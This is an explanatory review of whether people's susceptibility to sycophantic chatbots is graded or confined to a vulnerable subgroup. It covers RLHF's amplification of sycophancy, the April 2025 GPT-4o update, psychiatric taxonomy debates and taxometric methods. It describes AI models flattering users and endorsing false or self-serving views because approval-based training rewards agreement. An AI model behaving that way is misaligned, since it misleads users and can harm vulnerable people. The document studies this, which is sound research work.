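# Is susceptibility to sycophantic AI graded across the population or confined to a vulnerable subgroup?

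## What sycophantic AI is and what the two answers claim

Sycophantic AI is a chatbot or similar system that agrees with, flatters or validates its users more than the facts or the situation warrant. Most such systems run on large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers have linked the behaviour to effects ranging from feeling a little too sure of having been right in a quarrel to delusions. Users do not all react alike. Their susceptibility may vary by degree, as height does, or there may be a distinct group of vulnerable users, with everyone else more or less safe.

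Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, define AI sycophancy as excessive or uncritical alignment with whatever a user asserts, whether a fact, a judgement or a feeling. They attribute it to training data, optimisation targets and design choices that favour agreement over accuracy. In ordinary English a sycophant flatters the powerful for gain, but when applied to AI the word describes a pattern in the output and implies no motive.

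### Agreeing with a claim, validating a person

Most early research on sycophancy measured whether chatbots agree with false factual claims, such as that Nice is the capital of France, because these are easy to check. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a Science study of how flattering advice affects people's view of their own conflicts, gives that example and another in which a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies "You did what's right for you." The second reply contradicts the user's literal words, so a test that counts agreement would not score it as sycophantic, but it still gives the user the comfort they were probably hoping for. Cheng and colleagues call this social sycophancy, meaning affirmation of the user's actions, perspectives or self-image, usually with no outside fact to check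 it against. The Decoder highlighted another case from the study, about trash left in a park, in which a human respondent pushed back and OpenAI's model GPT-4o praised the user's intentions.

Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and found two kinds of sycophancy across them. One concerns the user's position (a factual claim or an opinion), and the other concerns the user as a person (their abilities, character or emotions). Either kind can be explicit, such as open praise, or implicit, such as leaving out criticism. Most of the papers (44) covered open capitulation on a checkable claim, while 12 covered explicit praise of the user's traits and only one covered implicit deference to the user's competence. The two kinds can overlap, since endorsing what someone did in a quarrel both takes their side and makes them feel better about themselves.

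Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. But the experts differed a good deal on which behaviours count as sycophantic. The reliability of any one expert's ratings was only 0.18, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. On a scale from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic), unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, while language that merely conveys deference averaged 0.21.

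These distinctions matter because people could be susceptible to one kind of sycophancy and not another. Ye and colleagues point to two benchmarks that rank the same models in opposite ways. Google's Gemini is the most sycophantic model on a test of factual capitulation and the least sycophantic on a test of social validation. People could be just as uneven, and someone who would never accept a wrong answer about a capital city may be easily swayed by praise. The effects also differ. In an experiment by Rathje and colleagues that the review describes, validating language mainly raised people's enjoyment of the chatbot, while one-sided facts mainly made their attitudes more extreme. A claim that some group is "susceptible to sycophancy" is therefore incomplete without the kind of sycophancy and the outcome.

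### Why training on approval produces it

Developers commonly finish training a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. Further training then makes the language model more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters tend to prefer answers that share their premises, the reward model will score those answers higher, and training will make the language model more likely to give them.

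Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and let p be the share of the model's answers that endorse the belief before this training. For light training of strength β, their result comes to roughly this:

change in agreement ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

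Training makes a model agree more often if agreeing answers earn more reward on average than correcting ones. If the model almost never endorses a given falsehood, training has little to amplify. Under heavier training, average rewards no longer reliably predict the result, because a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can dominate it.

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, and the company began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and its combined changes probably weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Users who tried the new version before launch had seemed to like it.

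Approval-based training exposes nearly every user to some sycophancy, and many users enjoy it. But exposure and enjoyment don't show who is susceptible, because a person can enjoy a compliment without changing their opinions.

### Dimension, taxon and cut-off

Blood pressure is a dimension. Everyone has a blood pressure, the values run continuously from low to high, and two people with similar readings are in nearly the same condition.

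Sickle-cell anaemia is a single-gene disease, and the people who have it form a taxon, a group with a real boundary. A child who inherits the sickle variant of one haemoglobin gene from both parents has the disease, while one copy is not enough to cause it. No one falls between having two copies and not having them. People within a taxon can still vary, and sickle-cell patients differ widely in how ill they become.

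People choose where to set a cut-off, so its existence is not evidence of a natural boundary. The standard American criteria for major depression, for example, require at least five of nine listed symptoms over the same two weeks, but a patient with four may feel almost as bad as a patient with five. The cut-off is still useful because clinicians have to decide whom to treat.

### The rival hypotheses

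Under the dimensional hypothesis, susceptibility to sycophancy varies across people the way height does. If everyone received the same amount of flattery, each person's beliefs, intentions or wellbeing would shift to some degree, and the shifts would range from small to large with no natural break. Any line between "vulnerable" and "resistant" users is a cut-off imposed on a continuous range. The hypothesis is compatible with very large differences between people and with the average person shifting only a little.

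Under the taxon hypothesis, people fall into two distinct groups. In the smaller group, an underlying condition, usually proposed to be a predisposition to psychosis, makes sycophancy dangerous. The same conversation has almost no effect on everyone else. The boundary between the groups would exist even if no one had found a way to measure it.

The taxon hypothesis combines two claims, that a boundary separates a vulnerable subgroup from everyone else and that people outside the subgroup are nearly immune. The first could be true without the second, since a population could contain a true taxon of extremely susceptible people while everyone else is moderately susceptible. Evidence that sycophancy affects ordinary users would therefore refute the claim of near-immunity but not the existence of the taxon.

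Average results do not distinguish between the hypotheses either. If a flattering chatbot raises people's belief that they were in the right by an average of one point on a seven-point scale, everyone may have moved by about a point, or one person in five may have moved by five points and the other four not at all.

An intermediate possibility is that susceptibility is graded but most of the severe harm falls on people at the high end. Height varies continuously, for example, yet nearly everyone who hits their head on a standard door frame is tall, even though tall people aren't a separate category. If susceptibility works like this, a hospital could still usefully identify a vulnerable subgroup, because the worst cases would come disproportionately from one part of the population. But the cutoff for that subgroup would be a matter of choice, and people just below it would be in almost as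 much danger as people just above it.

### How psychiatry came to ask the question

Psychiatrists and psychologists have had the same debate about mental disorders in general. In DSM-III, the 1980 edition of its diagnostic manual, the American Psychiatric Association treated disorders as categories that a patient either has or lacks. These categories gave the field a shared language and greatly reduced the differences between countries in how common each disorder appeared to be.

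In *The Hierarchical Taxonomy Of Psychopathology (HiTOP)*, Kotov, Krueger and colleagues (2017) described the problems with diagnosing mental disorders as categories. In the DSM-5 field trials, 40% of diagnoses failed to meet even a relaxed standard for agreement between clinicians, though the same disorders often showed excellent reliability when researchers scored them by degree. Many patients qualified for several disorders at once, while others were in obvious distress but qualified for none. Kotov and colleagues attributed much of this to arbitrary lines drawn across continuous phenomena, and they concluded that no mental disorder had yet been shown to be a discrete category.

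Their alternative, HiTOP, replaces the traditional diagnoses with dimensions, which Kotov and colleagues define as "differences in degree, rather than in kind". Social anxiety, for example, ranges from ease in company to distress in nearly every social situation. HiTOP groups symptoms that tend to occur together into syndromes, and related syndromes into broad spectra. *New diagnosis in psychiatry* counts six spectra and more than 100 fine-grained dimensions, including insomnia and suspiciousness. *Do We Need a Novel Framework for Classifying Psychopathology?* explains that a clinician using HiTOP reads the severity of a person's problems from a profile of symptoms instead of marking a disorder "present" or "absent".

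*Transdiagnostic Approaches to Mental Health Problems* finds that the evidence overwhelmingly favors continua, but acknowledges that categorical models, and hybrids of the two, still have defenders. The Association for Psychological Science's *Reclassifying Psychopathology* reports the criticism that HiTOP's developers started from the constructs of the old manual. The American Psychiatric Association has moved partway toward continua. Its road map for the next manual includes symptom dimensions, according to Psychiatric Times' *The Future DSM* (2026), and it set up a subcommittee on the subject, whose report Öngür, Abi-Dargham and colleagues (2026) published as *The Future of DSM*.

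It is uncertain how far any of this applies to chatbots. HiTOP covers symptoms and traits, whereas susceptibility is a reaction to something that happens to a person, and a reaction can start abruptly even when the underlying trait varies smoothly. Also, factor analysis, the main statistical tool behind HiTOP, groups related symptoms but does not by itself test whether the people who have them fall into separate groups.

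### Writing as if the answer were known

Researchers and clinicians who write about chatbots often favour one answer without arguing for it. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, describe AI-linked delusions as plausible "in vulnerable users" and want research to identify the populations most at risk. Cheng and colleagues conclude from their experiments, published in *Science*, that "almost anyone can be susceptible". The claim was slightly stronger in their preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which has "anyone" in italics, without "almost". Fortune's (2026) coverage of the *Science* study includes both views, linking delusional and suicidal behaviour to "vulnerable populations" and subtler sycophancy to a wide range of people.

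The two phrases refer to different outcomes, so they conflict less than they seem to. Hudon and Stip are concerned with psychosis, while Cheng and colleagues measured how people judged their own part in a conflict and whether they intended to make amends. Susceptibility to these milder effects could be widespread even if susceptibility to psychosis is concentrated in a vulnerable subgroup.

Each phrase also fits more than one hypothesis. "Vulnerable users" may mean a taxon or just the people at the top of a dimension. Hudon and Stip write of vulnerable individuals but place AI-related psychosis on a continuum with traditional psychotic disorders. They propose studying how hours of chatbot use combine with trauma, poor sleep and schizotypy (a tendency towards unusual beliefs and perceptions), which is a question of degree. "Almost anyone" rules out a nearly immune majority but is compatible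 with a small group who fare far worse.

### Whom to recruit and whom to protect

The two answers call for different study samples. If the danger is confined to a taxon that makes up 1% of the population, a sample of 800 ordinary volunteers will contain about eight of its members. Their reactions will barely affect the average, so researchers may conclude that sycophancy is harmless unless they deliberately recruit from the vulnerable group. If susceptibility is a dimension, ordinary volunteers provide information about the whole range, but the sample must include enough people at the high end.

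Someone designing a safeguard faces a similar choice between a targeted one, which covers only users the company has identified as higher-risk, and a universal one, such as training the model to flatter less. Targeting makes most sense if there is a taxon and a workable way to recognise its members. If susceptibility is a dimension, any threshold for protection leaves out people who are nearly as susceptible as some of those it covers.

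Policymakers have not yet chosen between the two answers. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) lists questions for officials and researchers to put to AI companies. One is about what a company does to identify and protect high-risk users, such as people who disclose mental health struggles, and another is about what it has done to assess effects on the general population. Ye and colleagues report that a California bill, SB 1119, defines excessively sycophantic behaviour as behaviour likely to "subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision making, or choice". A regulator applying that definition would have to decide whether "the user" means a typical user or an unusually susceptible one.

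## Defining and measuring susceptibility

A clinician who calls a chatbot user "vulnerable" may mean what the user was like beforehand, how much they chat, how strongly a conversation affects them or how badly things turned out. These often occur together, but any one can occur without the others.

### Four meanings of "vulnerable"

A prior trait is something the person has before using the chatbot, such as psychosis proneness, loneliness, need for approval or a habit of seeking reassurance. Exposure is the amount of sycophancy they receive, which depends on how long they chat, about what and with which model. Response is how much a given amount of sycophancy changes their beliefs, intentions or wellbeing, and only response is susceptibility. Severity of outcome is how bad the result is, from an overconfident email to a hospital admission.

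Each of the four could be distributed differently across the population. Exposure, for instance, divides people into users and non-users. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that a third had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support within the previous year, with use ranging from occasional to daily. Hospital admission is all-or-nothing. Two clear groups in data on chatbot use or admissions would therefore not show that people fall into two groups in how they respond.

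Exposure and response are especially easy to confuse, because heavy users report more problems. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises a four-week randomised trial by Fang and colleagues. The assigned conditions had no significant effect, but people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. Loneliness may have led to heavy use, or heavy use to loneliness, but neither would mean that heavy users react more strongly to the same conversation.

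Frequent AI users may even react less to flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,510 American adults make ten decisions each, some after talking to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot mostly offered arguments for whatever the person was already leaning towards. Even so, it brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations (SD, a typical distance from the average), probably because it also gave them useful information. This effect was larger among people who used AI at least weekly, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that experienced users have learned to discount the flattery. But the study compared chatting with not chatting, so the result mixes people's reactions to flattery with their reactions to information.

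### Susceptibility as a slope

A simple equation separates the parts:

Y = a_i + b_i × S + error

Say Y is how strongly person i believes they were in the right in a quarrel, on a scale from 1 to 7. S is the amount of sycophancy, 0 for a neutral chatbot and 1 for a flattering one. The person's starting point, a_i, is their typical answer after a neutral conversation. Their susceptibility is the slope, b_i, which is the number of points that flattery adds. The error covers other variation between answers, such as mood or a careless click.

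Suppose Anna typically answers 6 whichever chatbot she talks to, while Ben answers 3 after the neutral one and 5 after the flattering one. Anna ends up surer of herself than Ben because her starting point is high, but her slope is zero because flattery doesn't change her answer.

In these terms, a prior trait is a possible predictor of b_i, exposure is S, and severity concerns how extreme Y becomes. The slopes b_i spread smoothly across the population under the dimensional hypothesis and form two clusters, the larger one near zero, under the taxon hypothesis. A person has a separate slope for each outcome and each kind of sycophancy.

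### Why one condition per person is not enough

Most experiments on sycophancy randomly assign each participant to one chatbot. Ben would then give a 3 or a 5 but not both, so no one could calculate his slope. Researchers can still calculate the average slope, because random assignment makes the two groups alike apart from the chatbot. Also asking Ben for a rating before the conversation doesn't solve the problem, because his view might have changed after discussing the quarrel with any chatbot, or he might have answered differently the second time anyway.

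Researchers can also test whether sycophancy has a larger effect on people with more of some trait. Cheng and colleagues ran several such tests, and only one result remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Sycophancy had a larger effect on how right people felt if they had more favourable attitudes to AI. These tests detect only the variation in susceptibility that is associated with a measured trait, so they could miss a taxon whose members differ from everyone else in some unmeasured way.

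### What comparing the spread of answers can add

A trial with one condition per person does contain a further clue, which is how widely the answers spread in each group. If flattery adds exactly one point to everyone's answer, the whole distribution moves up and its spread stays the same. *Comparing type 1 and type 2 error rates of different tests* explains that a whole family of tests for varying effects rests on this fact. In the slope model, if the error is equally large in both groups,

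variance with flattery = variance without flattery + variance of b_i + 2 × covariance of a_i and b_i

Unequal variances (squared SDs) are a sign that slopes differ. Mills, Higgins and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Heterogeneity of Intervention Effects Using Analysis and Meta-analysis of Differences*, also claim the converse, that varying effects always make the variances unequal. That is wrong because, when people with low starting points have steep slopes, the covariance between starting points and slopes is negative and can exactly cancel the variance of the slopes.

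According to *Can the potential benefit of individualizing treatment be assessed* (Galanter, Carone and colleagues, 2022), the SD of the individual effects can be anything from the difference between the two groups' SDs to their sum. If answers have an SD of 1.5 points in both groups, the SD of the effects could be anywhere from 0 to 3 points. If the SD is 1.5 with the neutral chatbot and 1.8 with the flattering one, the effects must vary between people, but their SD could still be anywhere from 0.3 to 3.3. *Beyond Conditional Averages* (2022) says that narrowing the range requires an assumption about how a person's effect relates to their untreated outcome, and that the trial's data cannot test this assumption.

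A smaller variance under treatment does, however, mean that the effect tends to be lower for people whose untreated scores are higher, a result that *Decomposing Treatment Effect Variation* (2016) credits to Raudenbush and Bloom. In a trial of online therapy for depression that Mills and colleagues use as an example, depression scores at four months had an SD of 11.2 among treated patients and 13.5 among those on the waiting list. The therapy had helped the most depressed patients most, which narrowed the spread of scores. But even with 210 patients, the statistical evidence for a difference in variance was weak. In simulations, Mills and colleagues found that single trials rarely detect such differences unless the differences are very large.

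Sycophancy could also narrow the spread of scores because the scale has a maximum. Someone who already answers 7 out of 7 can't score higher, so flattery can raise only the scores of people below them. *Interindividual Variability in Functional Food Clinical Trials* lists selective dropout as another possible cause and recommends treating a difference in variance as a screening result to be followed up with repeated measurements.

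Even the exact SD of the slopes would not be enough to tell whether there is a taxon. In the earlier example, one person in five moves by five points and the rest don't move at all, so the slopes have an average of 1 and an SD of 2. A bell curve can have the same average and SD.

Comparing the full distributions of outcomes shows where in the range two groups differ. *Estimating heterogeneity of treatment effect in psychiatric clinical trials* describes a trial of the antidepressant venlafaxine in which both the drug and placebo groups included patients who improved greatly and patients who didn't improve at all. The drug beat placebo only in the middle of the range. But the two groups contained different patients, so the comparison can't show how any of them would have done on the other treatment.

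### How many answers it takes to measure one person

Showing everyone both chatbots makes individual slopes measurable in principle, but a single answer to each is mostly noise. Suppose true slopes have an SD of 0.5 points and the error in a single answer has an SD of 1.5. A researcher collects n answers per condition from one person, averages them and subtracts. Each average has an error variance of 2.25/n, and the subtraction adds the two together, giving 4.5/n. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* defines reliability as the share of the total variance that comes from real differences between people, so here

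reliability = 0.25 / (0.25 + 4.5/n)

The third column of the table shows a hypothetical case in which true slopes follow a bell curve with an average of 1 point and only about 2% of people have a true slope below zero.

| Answers per condition | Reliability | People who appear to have a slope below zero | Reliability with as much noise as in attention tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 32% | 0.01 |
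| 10 | 0.36 | 12% | 0.07 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 5% | 0.22 |

If participants gave only one answer per condition, almost a third would seem immune to flattery or even put off by it, even though nearly all participants are somewhat susceptible. A researcher could easily mistake that third for a resistant group. The same problem arises with the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. The mismatch usually slows them down. *Are There Reliable Qualitative Individual Difference in Cognition?* discusses a dataset in which nine people appeared to be faster with mismatched words, but the spread of observed effects includes trial-to-trial noise as well as real differences between people.

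The assumed figures may be optimistic. They set the SD of true slopes at a third of the SD of the error, but the median ratio across the datasets in *Attentional control data collection* was only 0.12. The table's last column uses this lower ratio, at which a reliability of 0.69 would take about 310 answers per condition instead of 40. Attention tasks mostly measure reaction times, and opinions about a quarrel may be more or less noisy than reaction times.

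An experiment can show a strong average effect and still measure individual differences poorly, which *Reliability and statistical power* describes as a paradox. The Stroop effect shows up even in small samples, yet when researchers test the same people twice, the two sets of scores often agree poorly. An effect can be easy to demonstrate because nearly everyone shows it to a similar degree, which leaves little real variation to measure. Sycophancy could likewise have a clear, repeatable average effect in an experiment from which researchers could learn almost nothing about which participants are most susceptible.

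Unreliable slopes also correlate more weakly with the traits that predict susceptibility. If need for approval truly correlated at 0.5 with susceptibility, a study with ten answers per condition would find a correlation of about 0.30, and a study with one answer per condition would find about 0.11. A weak correlation could therefore mean that the trait hardly matters or that the study measured the slopes unreliably.

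### What the existing questionnaires measure

In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) developed an eight-item scale of how sycophantic a chatbot seems. They had 877 people each read a conversation between a chatbot and someone else and then rate the chatbot. The items cover uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as "Showed excessive flattery") and excitement. Participants gave higher scores to chatbots instructed to flatter than to those instructed to challenge the user, with a gap of 2.3 SDs in one sample and 1.6 in the next. When three language models applied the scale to 838 conversations, their scores also distinguished the two kinds of chatbot.

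The correlations published by Rehani and colleagues describe how readers perceived the chatbots, not which readers are susceptible to sycophancy. Sycophancy scores correlated with readers' ratings of the chatbot's agreeableness at 0.47 in one sample and 0.26 in another. Readers also rated the chatbot's empathy and trustworthiness, and they found obsequious chatbots less trustworthy and excited ones more trustworthy. The paper does not report how any of this relates to the readers' own personalities.

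In the slope model, then, the scale measures S. Rehani and colleagues caution that flattery may be harder to notice for the person receiving it. If the most susceptible people notice it least, a study that used participants' own ratings of the chatbot instead of outside raters' would underestimate how much flattery those people received.

In questionnaires on reassurance seeking, people report how often they check whether others really care about them. In those on need for approval, they report how far other people's opinions guide what they do. Both measure prior traits, as do the scales in Buck and Maheux's psychosis-risk survey. A high score on such a scale doesn't show that a person responds more to a flattering chatbot, though people who crave approval plausibly do. They might instead use the chatbot more, or be so used to compliments that one more makes little difference.

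Scales of problematic AI use mainly measure outcomes, such as being unable to stop or neglecting other things. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating* and found that many of the scales mix different things in one score. One combines difficulty stopping with "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" and with always preferring ChatGPT for finding information, which may only mean that the person finds it useful. Another counts "seeking external validation" as part of dependence on AI. That is close to need for approval, so a correlation between this scale and a need-for-approval questionnaire would partly reflect the overlap in what they measure.

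Researchers also borrowed many of the criteria from other addictions. One study included seven items from a fast-food addiction scale. Dagnino and colleagues object that this assumes problematic AI use has the same structure as gambling or gaming, when studies ought to test whether it does.

Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, counts at least seven such instruments, all at an early stage of validation. The prevalence figures vary widely. In a study of Chinese adolescents, 17% were dependent on AI at first and 24% a semester later, while a survey of 248 Zimbabwean undergraduates found addictive use in 33%. Vasiliu attributes the variation to differences in measures, cultures and study designs, and considers the line between heavy and problematic use still unclear. These percentages also depend on where researchers set the cut-off.

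None of these instruments measures a slope, and combining them doesn't produce one. A person with a slope of 0.2 who receives ten units of sycophancy shifts by two points, and so does a person with a slope of 2 who receives one unit. They could get the same score on a problematic-use scale even though the second person is ten times as susceptible.

### A design that would measure slopes

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment comes closest. Each participant made three or four decisions in each of three conditions: without AI, after talking to the ordinary chatbot, and after talking to a more sycophantic one. The extra sycophancy removed most of the convergence that the ordinary chatbot had produced. But with so few answers per condition, and the noise assumed above, an individual slope would have a reliability of only 0.14 to 0.18. Conlon and Schwardmann report differences between groups of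 people but no individual slopes.

Longer studies have collected many more answers per person but kept each person on one kind of chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had each participant talk to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day for three weeks. In a separate study, 500 people tried all three styles, but they only chose which chatbot to continue with and gave their reasons. Most (54.6%) picked the sycophantic one, which shows their preference but not how much the chatbot changed them.

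Kirk and colleagues tested five doses of relationship-seeking behaviour (acting warm, personal and friend-like) rather than sycophancy. They set the dose by adjusting the model's internal activity and kept each person on one dose for four weeks. They then grouped participants by whether their liking for the chatbot and their sadness when conversations ended had risen or fallen. In 23% of participants, sadness grew while liking declined. These groups describe change over time at a fixed dose, not a dose-response slope, and sorting people into "up" and "down" also imposes a cut-off.

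To measure slopes, a study needs many conversations per person at several levels of sycophancy. Participants could have 40 short conversations with each of three chatbots (neutral, moderately flattering and strongly flattering), bringing a new dilemma every time. A computer would pick the chatbot at random, so that participants couldn't save their worst quarrels for the most flattering one. Participants would rate how right they thought they were before and after each conversation, on the same scale, and outside raters would check the transcripts with the Social Sycophancy Scale.

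If the three levels are evenly spaced, the middle one doesn't improve the estimate of a straight-line slope, so the reliability stays at 0.69, but it does show whether the line is straight. Kirk and colleagues found that attachment peaked at a moderate dose and fell at the highest. If sycophancy works the same way, someone could be strongly swayed by tactful agreement but repelled by gushing, and comparing only the two extremes would make them look immune.

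Completing 120 conversations would be a considerable burden for participants. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants took about six minutes per decision, so 120 conversations would take 12 hours, or 36 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues kept 89% of their participants through a month of weekday sessions, but those conversations lasted only 5 to 10 minutes. Measuring how much slopes vary in the population would require fewer answers. A multilevel model, which estimates everyone's slopes together, can estimate that variation fairly well with several hundred participants, even when each person's own slope remains uncertain.

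Earlier flattery might also affect later answers. Conlon and Schwardmann found no trend across their ten decisions, but those took only about an hour. Over three weeks, participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot. The order of the chatbots should therefore be random, and the analysis should account for session number. Repeating the study a month later would show whether the same people still had the steepest slopes. If they didn't, susceptibility would be more like a passing state than a lasting trait.

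Different kinds of sycophancy need separate slopes. *AI Sycophancy: When It's Good, and When It's Not*, an article from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes an experiment the initiative's researchers are running that varies both how far a chatbot slants its facts towards the user's beliefs and how much it flatters. Experiments can't measure slopes for severe outcomes, because no one can ethically try to make participants delusional. A slope for quarrels would help estimate the risk of psychosis only if the two turned out to be related.

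The choice of statistical model also matters. *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*, a paper on people's tendency to believe repeated statements, uses the standard multilevel model, in which individual effects follow a bell curve. Applied to sycophancy, that model would assume from the start that susceptibility is graded. Researchers would have to compare it with a model that allows two clusters of slopes, and they would need enough answers to tell the clusters apart. For example, if two equally large groups had slopes that differed by one point, the estimated slopes would form a single hump with ten answers per condition but two humps with 40.

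## Testing whether the data contain a separate group

The number of humps in a histogram of several hundred people's slopes does not reliably show whether susceptibility is a dimension or a taxon. The histogram can have one hump when the sample contains two groups, or two humps when it contains no separate groups.

### Why a histogram is not enough

Two equally large bell curves with the same SD merge into a single hump unless their averages are more than two SDs apart. Men are about 13 cm taller than women on average, and heights within each sex have an SD of about 7 cm, so a histogram of adult heights shows one broad hump. If each person gives only ten answers per condition, the error in each estimated slope has an SD of 0.67. Two groups whose slopes differ by one point are then only 1.5 SDs apart, so their estimated slopes also form a single hump.

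A questionnaire can also create humps. Suppose researchers ask adults whether they are taller than 169 cm, 170 cm and 171 cm, and count the yes answers. Almost everyone will score 0 or 3, although height is continuous. If the questions are about 190, 195 and 200 cm instead, most people will score 0 and a few will form a long tail, which could be mistaken for a small abnormal group. Questions about rare, severe symptoms produce this kind of skew. Merging separately recruited patients and healthy volunteers can also produce two humps.

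The top of the rating scale can also create a false group. People who answer 7 out of 7 from the start cannot go any higher, so they might form a cluster at zero in a histogram of slopes and appear immune.

Real data confirm that the shape of the scores is a poor guide to whether there is a separate group. *Categorical versus dimensional structure of autism spectrum disorder* (Frazier, Chetcuti and colleagues, 2023) analysed eye-tracking, clinicians' observations and parents' reports. Some scores had two humps, some were close to a bell curve and some were skewed, yet more formal tests leaned towards a category for all of them. By contrast, *Dimensional latent structure of internet gaming disorder symptoms in four representative surveys* (Kliem, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) found that heavily skewed symptom scores were dimensional.

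### The idea behind taxometric analysis

The psychologist Paul Meehl and his colleagues began developing taxometric analysis in the 1960s. Meehl wanted to know whether people with schizotypy form a separate group, or taxon. The method examines how several indicators of the same trait relate to one another, rather than how a single score is distributed.

Ruscio (2015), in *Taxometrics*, illustrates the idea with height, voice pitch and sensitivity to nonverbal cues, three indicators that differ between men and women. Suppose that voice pitch and nonverbal sensitivity are unrelated among women and also among men. The two will still be related in a mixed crowd, because women tend to have higher voices and greater sensitivity. If a researcher sorts the crowd by height, the shortest tenth will be nearly all women and the tallest tenth nearly all men, so the relationship will almost vanish at both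 ends. It will be strongest in the middle, where men and women mix.

A formula describes how strong the relationship is. If a share p of some set of people belongs to one group and the rest to another, and the indicators are unrelated within each group, then

covariance of two indicators = p(1 − p) × (group difference on one) × (group difference on the other)

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the groups are equally mixed and falls to zero when everyone is in the same group. If susceptibility is graded, there are no groups to mix, so the relationship stays about equally strong across the whole range.

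### Choosing the indicators

Everything depends on having indicators that would separate the groups if they existed. Stamovlasis, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2018), in *Illustration of Step-Wise Latent Class Modeling With Covariates and Taxometric Analysis*, list the usual requirements:

- at least 300 people
- at least two indicators, each with four or more ordered values
- suspected groups at least 1.25 SDs apart on each indicator
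- correlations between indicators of no more than 0.30 within each suspected group

The last requirement exists because indicators that are strongly related within the groups will be related everywhere along the sorted list, which hides the peak in the middle. Stamovlasis and colleagues note that strength on one requirement can make up for weakness on another. Frazier and colleagues expected their own shortfalls on these requirements to make a category harder to find, so a categorical result deserves more weight and a dimensional one less.

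To check these requirements, researchers must assign people to provisional groups, usually with a cut-off. Kliem and colleagues compared adolescents who met at least five of nine gaming criteria with the rest, and found differences of 2.3 to 3.1 SDs on every indicator. Gaps that large show that the indicators are sensitive enough, but they are not evidence of a taxon, because people selected for high scores will always score higher than everyone else.

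For susceptibility to sycophancy, the indicators should be slopes, such as how much flattery raises a person's belief that they were right in a quarrel, how much it lowers their willingness to apologise, and how much it raises their confidence in a risky plan. If the groups' slopes differ by one point and everyone within a group has the same true slope, then with eight answers per condition the groups would be 1.33 SDs apart, just above the required 1.25. A taxometric analysis could therefore work even when a histogram of the data shows only one hump.

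The three slopes should come from separate conversations. If one conversation supplies all three ratings, a participant's bad mood that day will affect them all, and the slopes will correlate within groups for reasons unrelated to susceptibility. Each person would therefore have 48 conversations, eight with each of two chatbots for each of three outcomes.

### MAMBAC with ten people

MAMBAC stands for "mean above minus below a cut". The researcher sorts people by one indicator (the input) and cuts the sorted list at a series of points. At each cut, the researcher takes the average of a second indicator (the output) among the people above the cut and subtracts the average among those below.

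Imagine ten people sorted, from least to most, by how much flattery raised their belief that they were right. Each person's output is the number of points by which their willingness to apologise fell. If the last four form a taxon, the ten outputs might be 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 4, 5, 5 and 4. If susceptibility is a dimension, they might be 0, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 5.

With the taxon, a cut after the sixth person leaves an average of 4.5 above the cut and 0.5 below it, a difference of 4.0. A cut after the second person leaves 2.5 above and 0.5 below, a difference of only 2.0, because the upper group now includes four unsusceptible people who lower its average.

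| Cut after person | Difference if there is a taxon | Difference if there is a dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

The taxon produces a peak at the boundary between the groups, whereas the dimension produces what *On the structure of psychoeducational constructs* calls a "bowl-shaped" curve. A cut near either end of a dimension separates a few extreme people from everyone else, while a cut in the middle leaves many average people on both sides.

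Real analyses use hundreds or thousands of people and many more cuts. Researchers pair each indicator as input with each of the others as output, so three indicators give six curves, which they usually average.

### MAXEIG and L-Mode

MAXEIG, short for "maximum eigenvalue", applies the height-and-voice idea to three or more indicators. The researcher again sorts people by one indicator, then divides the list into overlapping windows, with neighbouring windows typically sharing 90% of their people. Within each window, the researcher calculates the largest eigenvalue of the covariances among the remaining indicators, a single number for how strongly they vary together. A taxon produces a peak at the window where members and non-members are most evenly mixed, while a dimension produces a roughly flat line. An older version, MAXCOV, uses the covariance of two indicators and gives very similar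 results.

L-Mode, short for "latent mode", uses factor analysis to combine all the indicators into one score per person. The researcher then plots the distribution of those scores, which should have two humps if there is a taxon and one if there is a dimension.

Averaging several indicators removes some of the noise that affects a histogram of just one. If three slopes each separate two groups by 1.5 SDs and their errors are independent, their average separates the groups by 2.6 SDs, which is enough for two humps to appear. Skewed questions can still distort the histogram.

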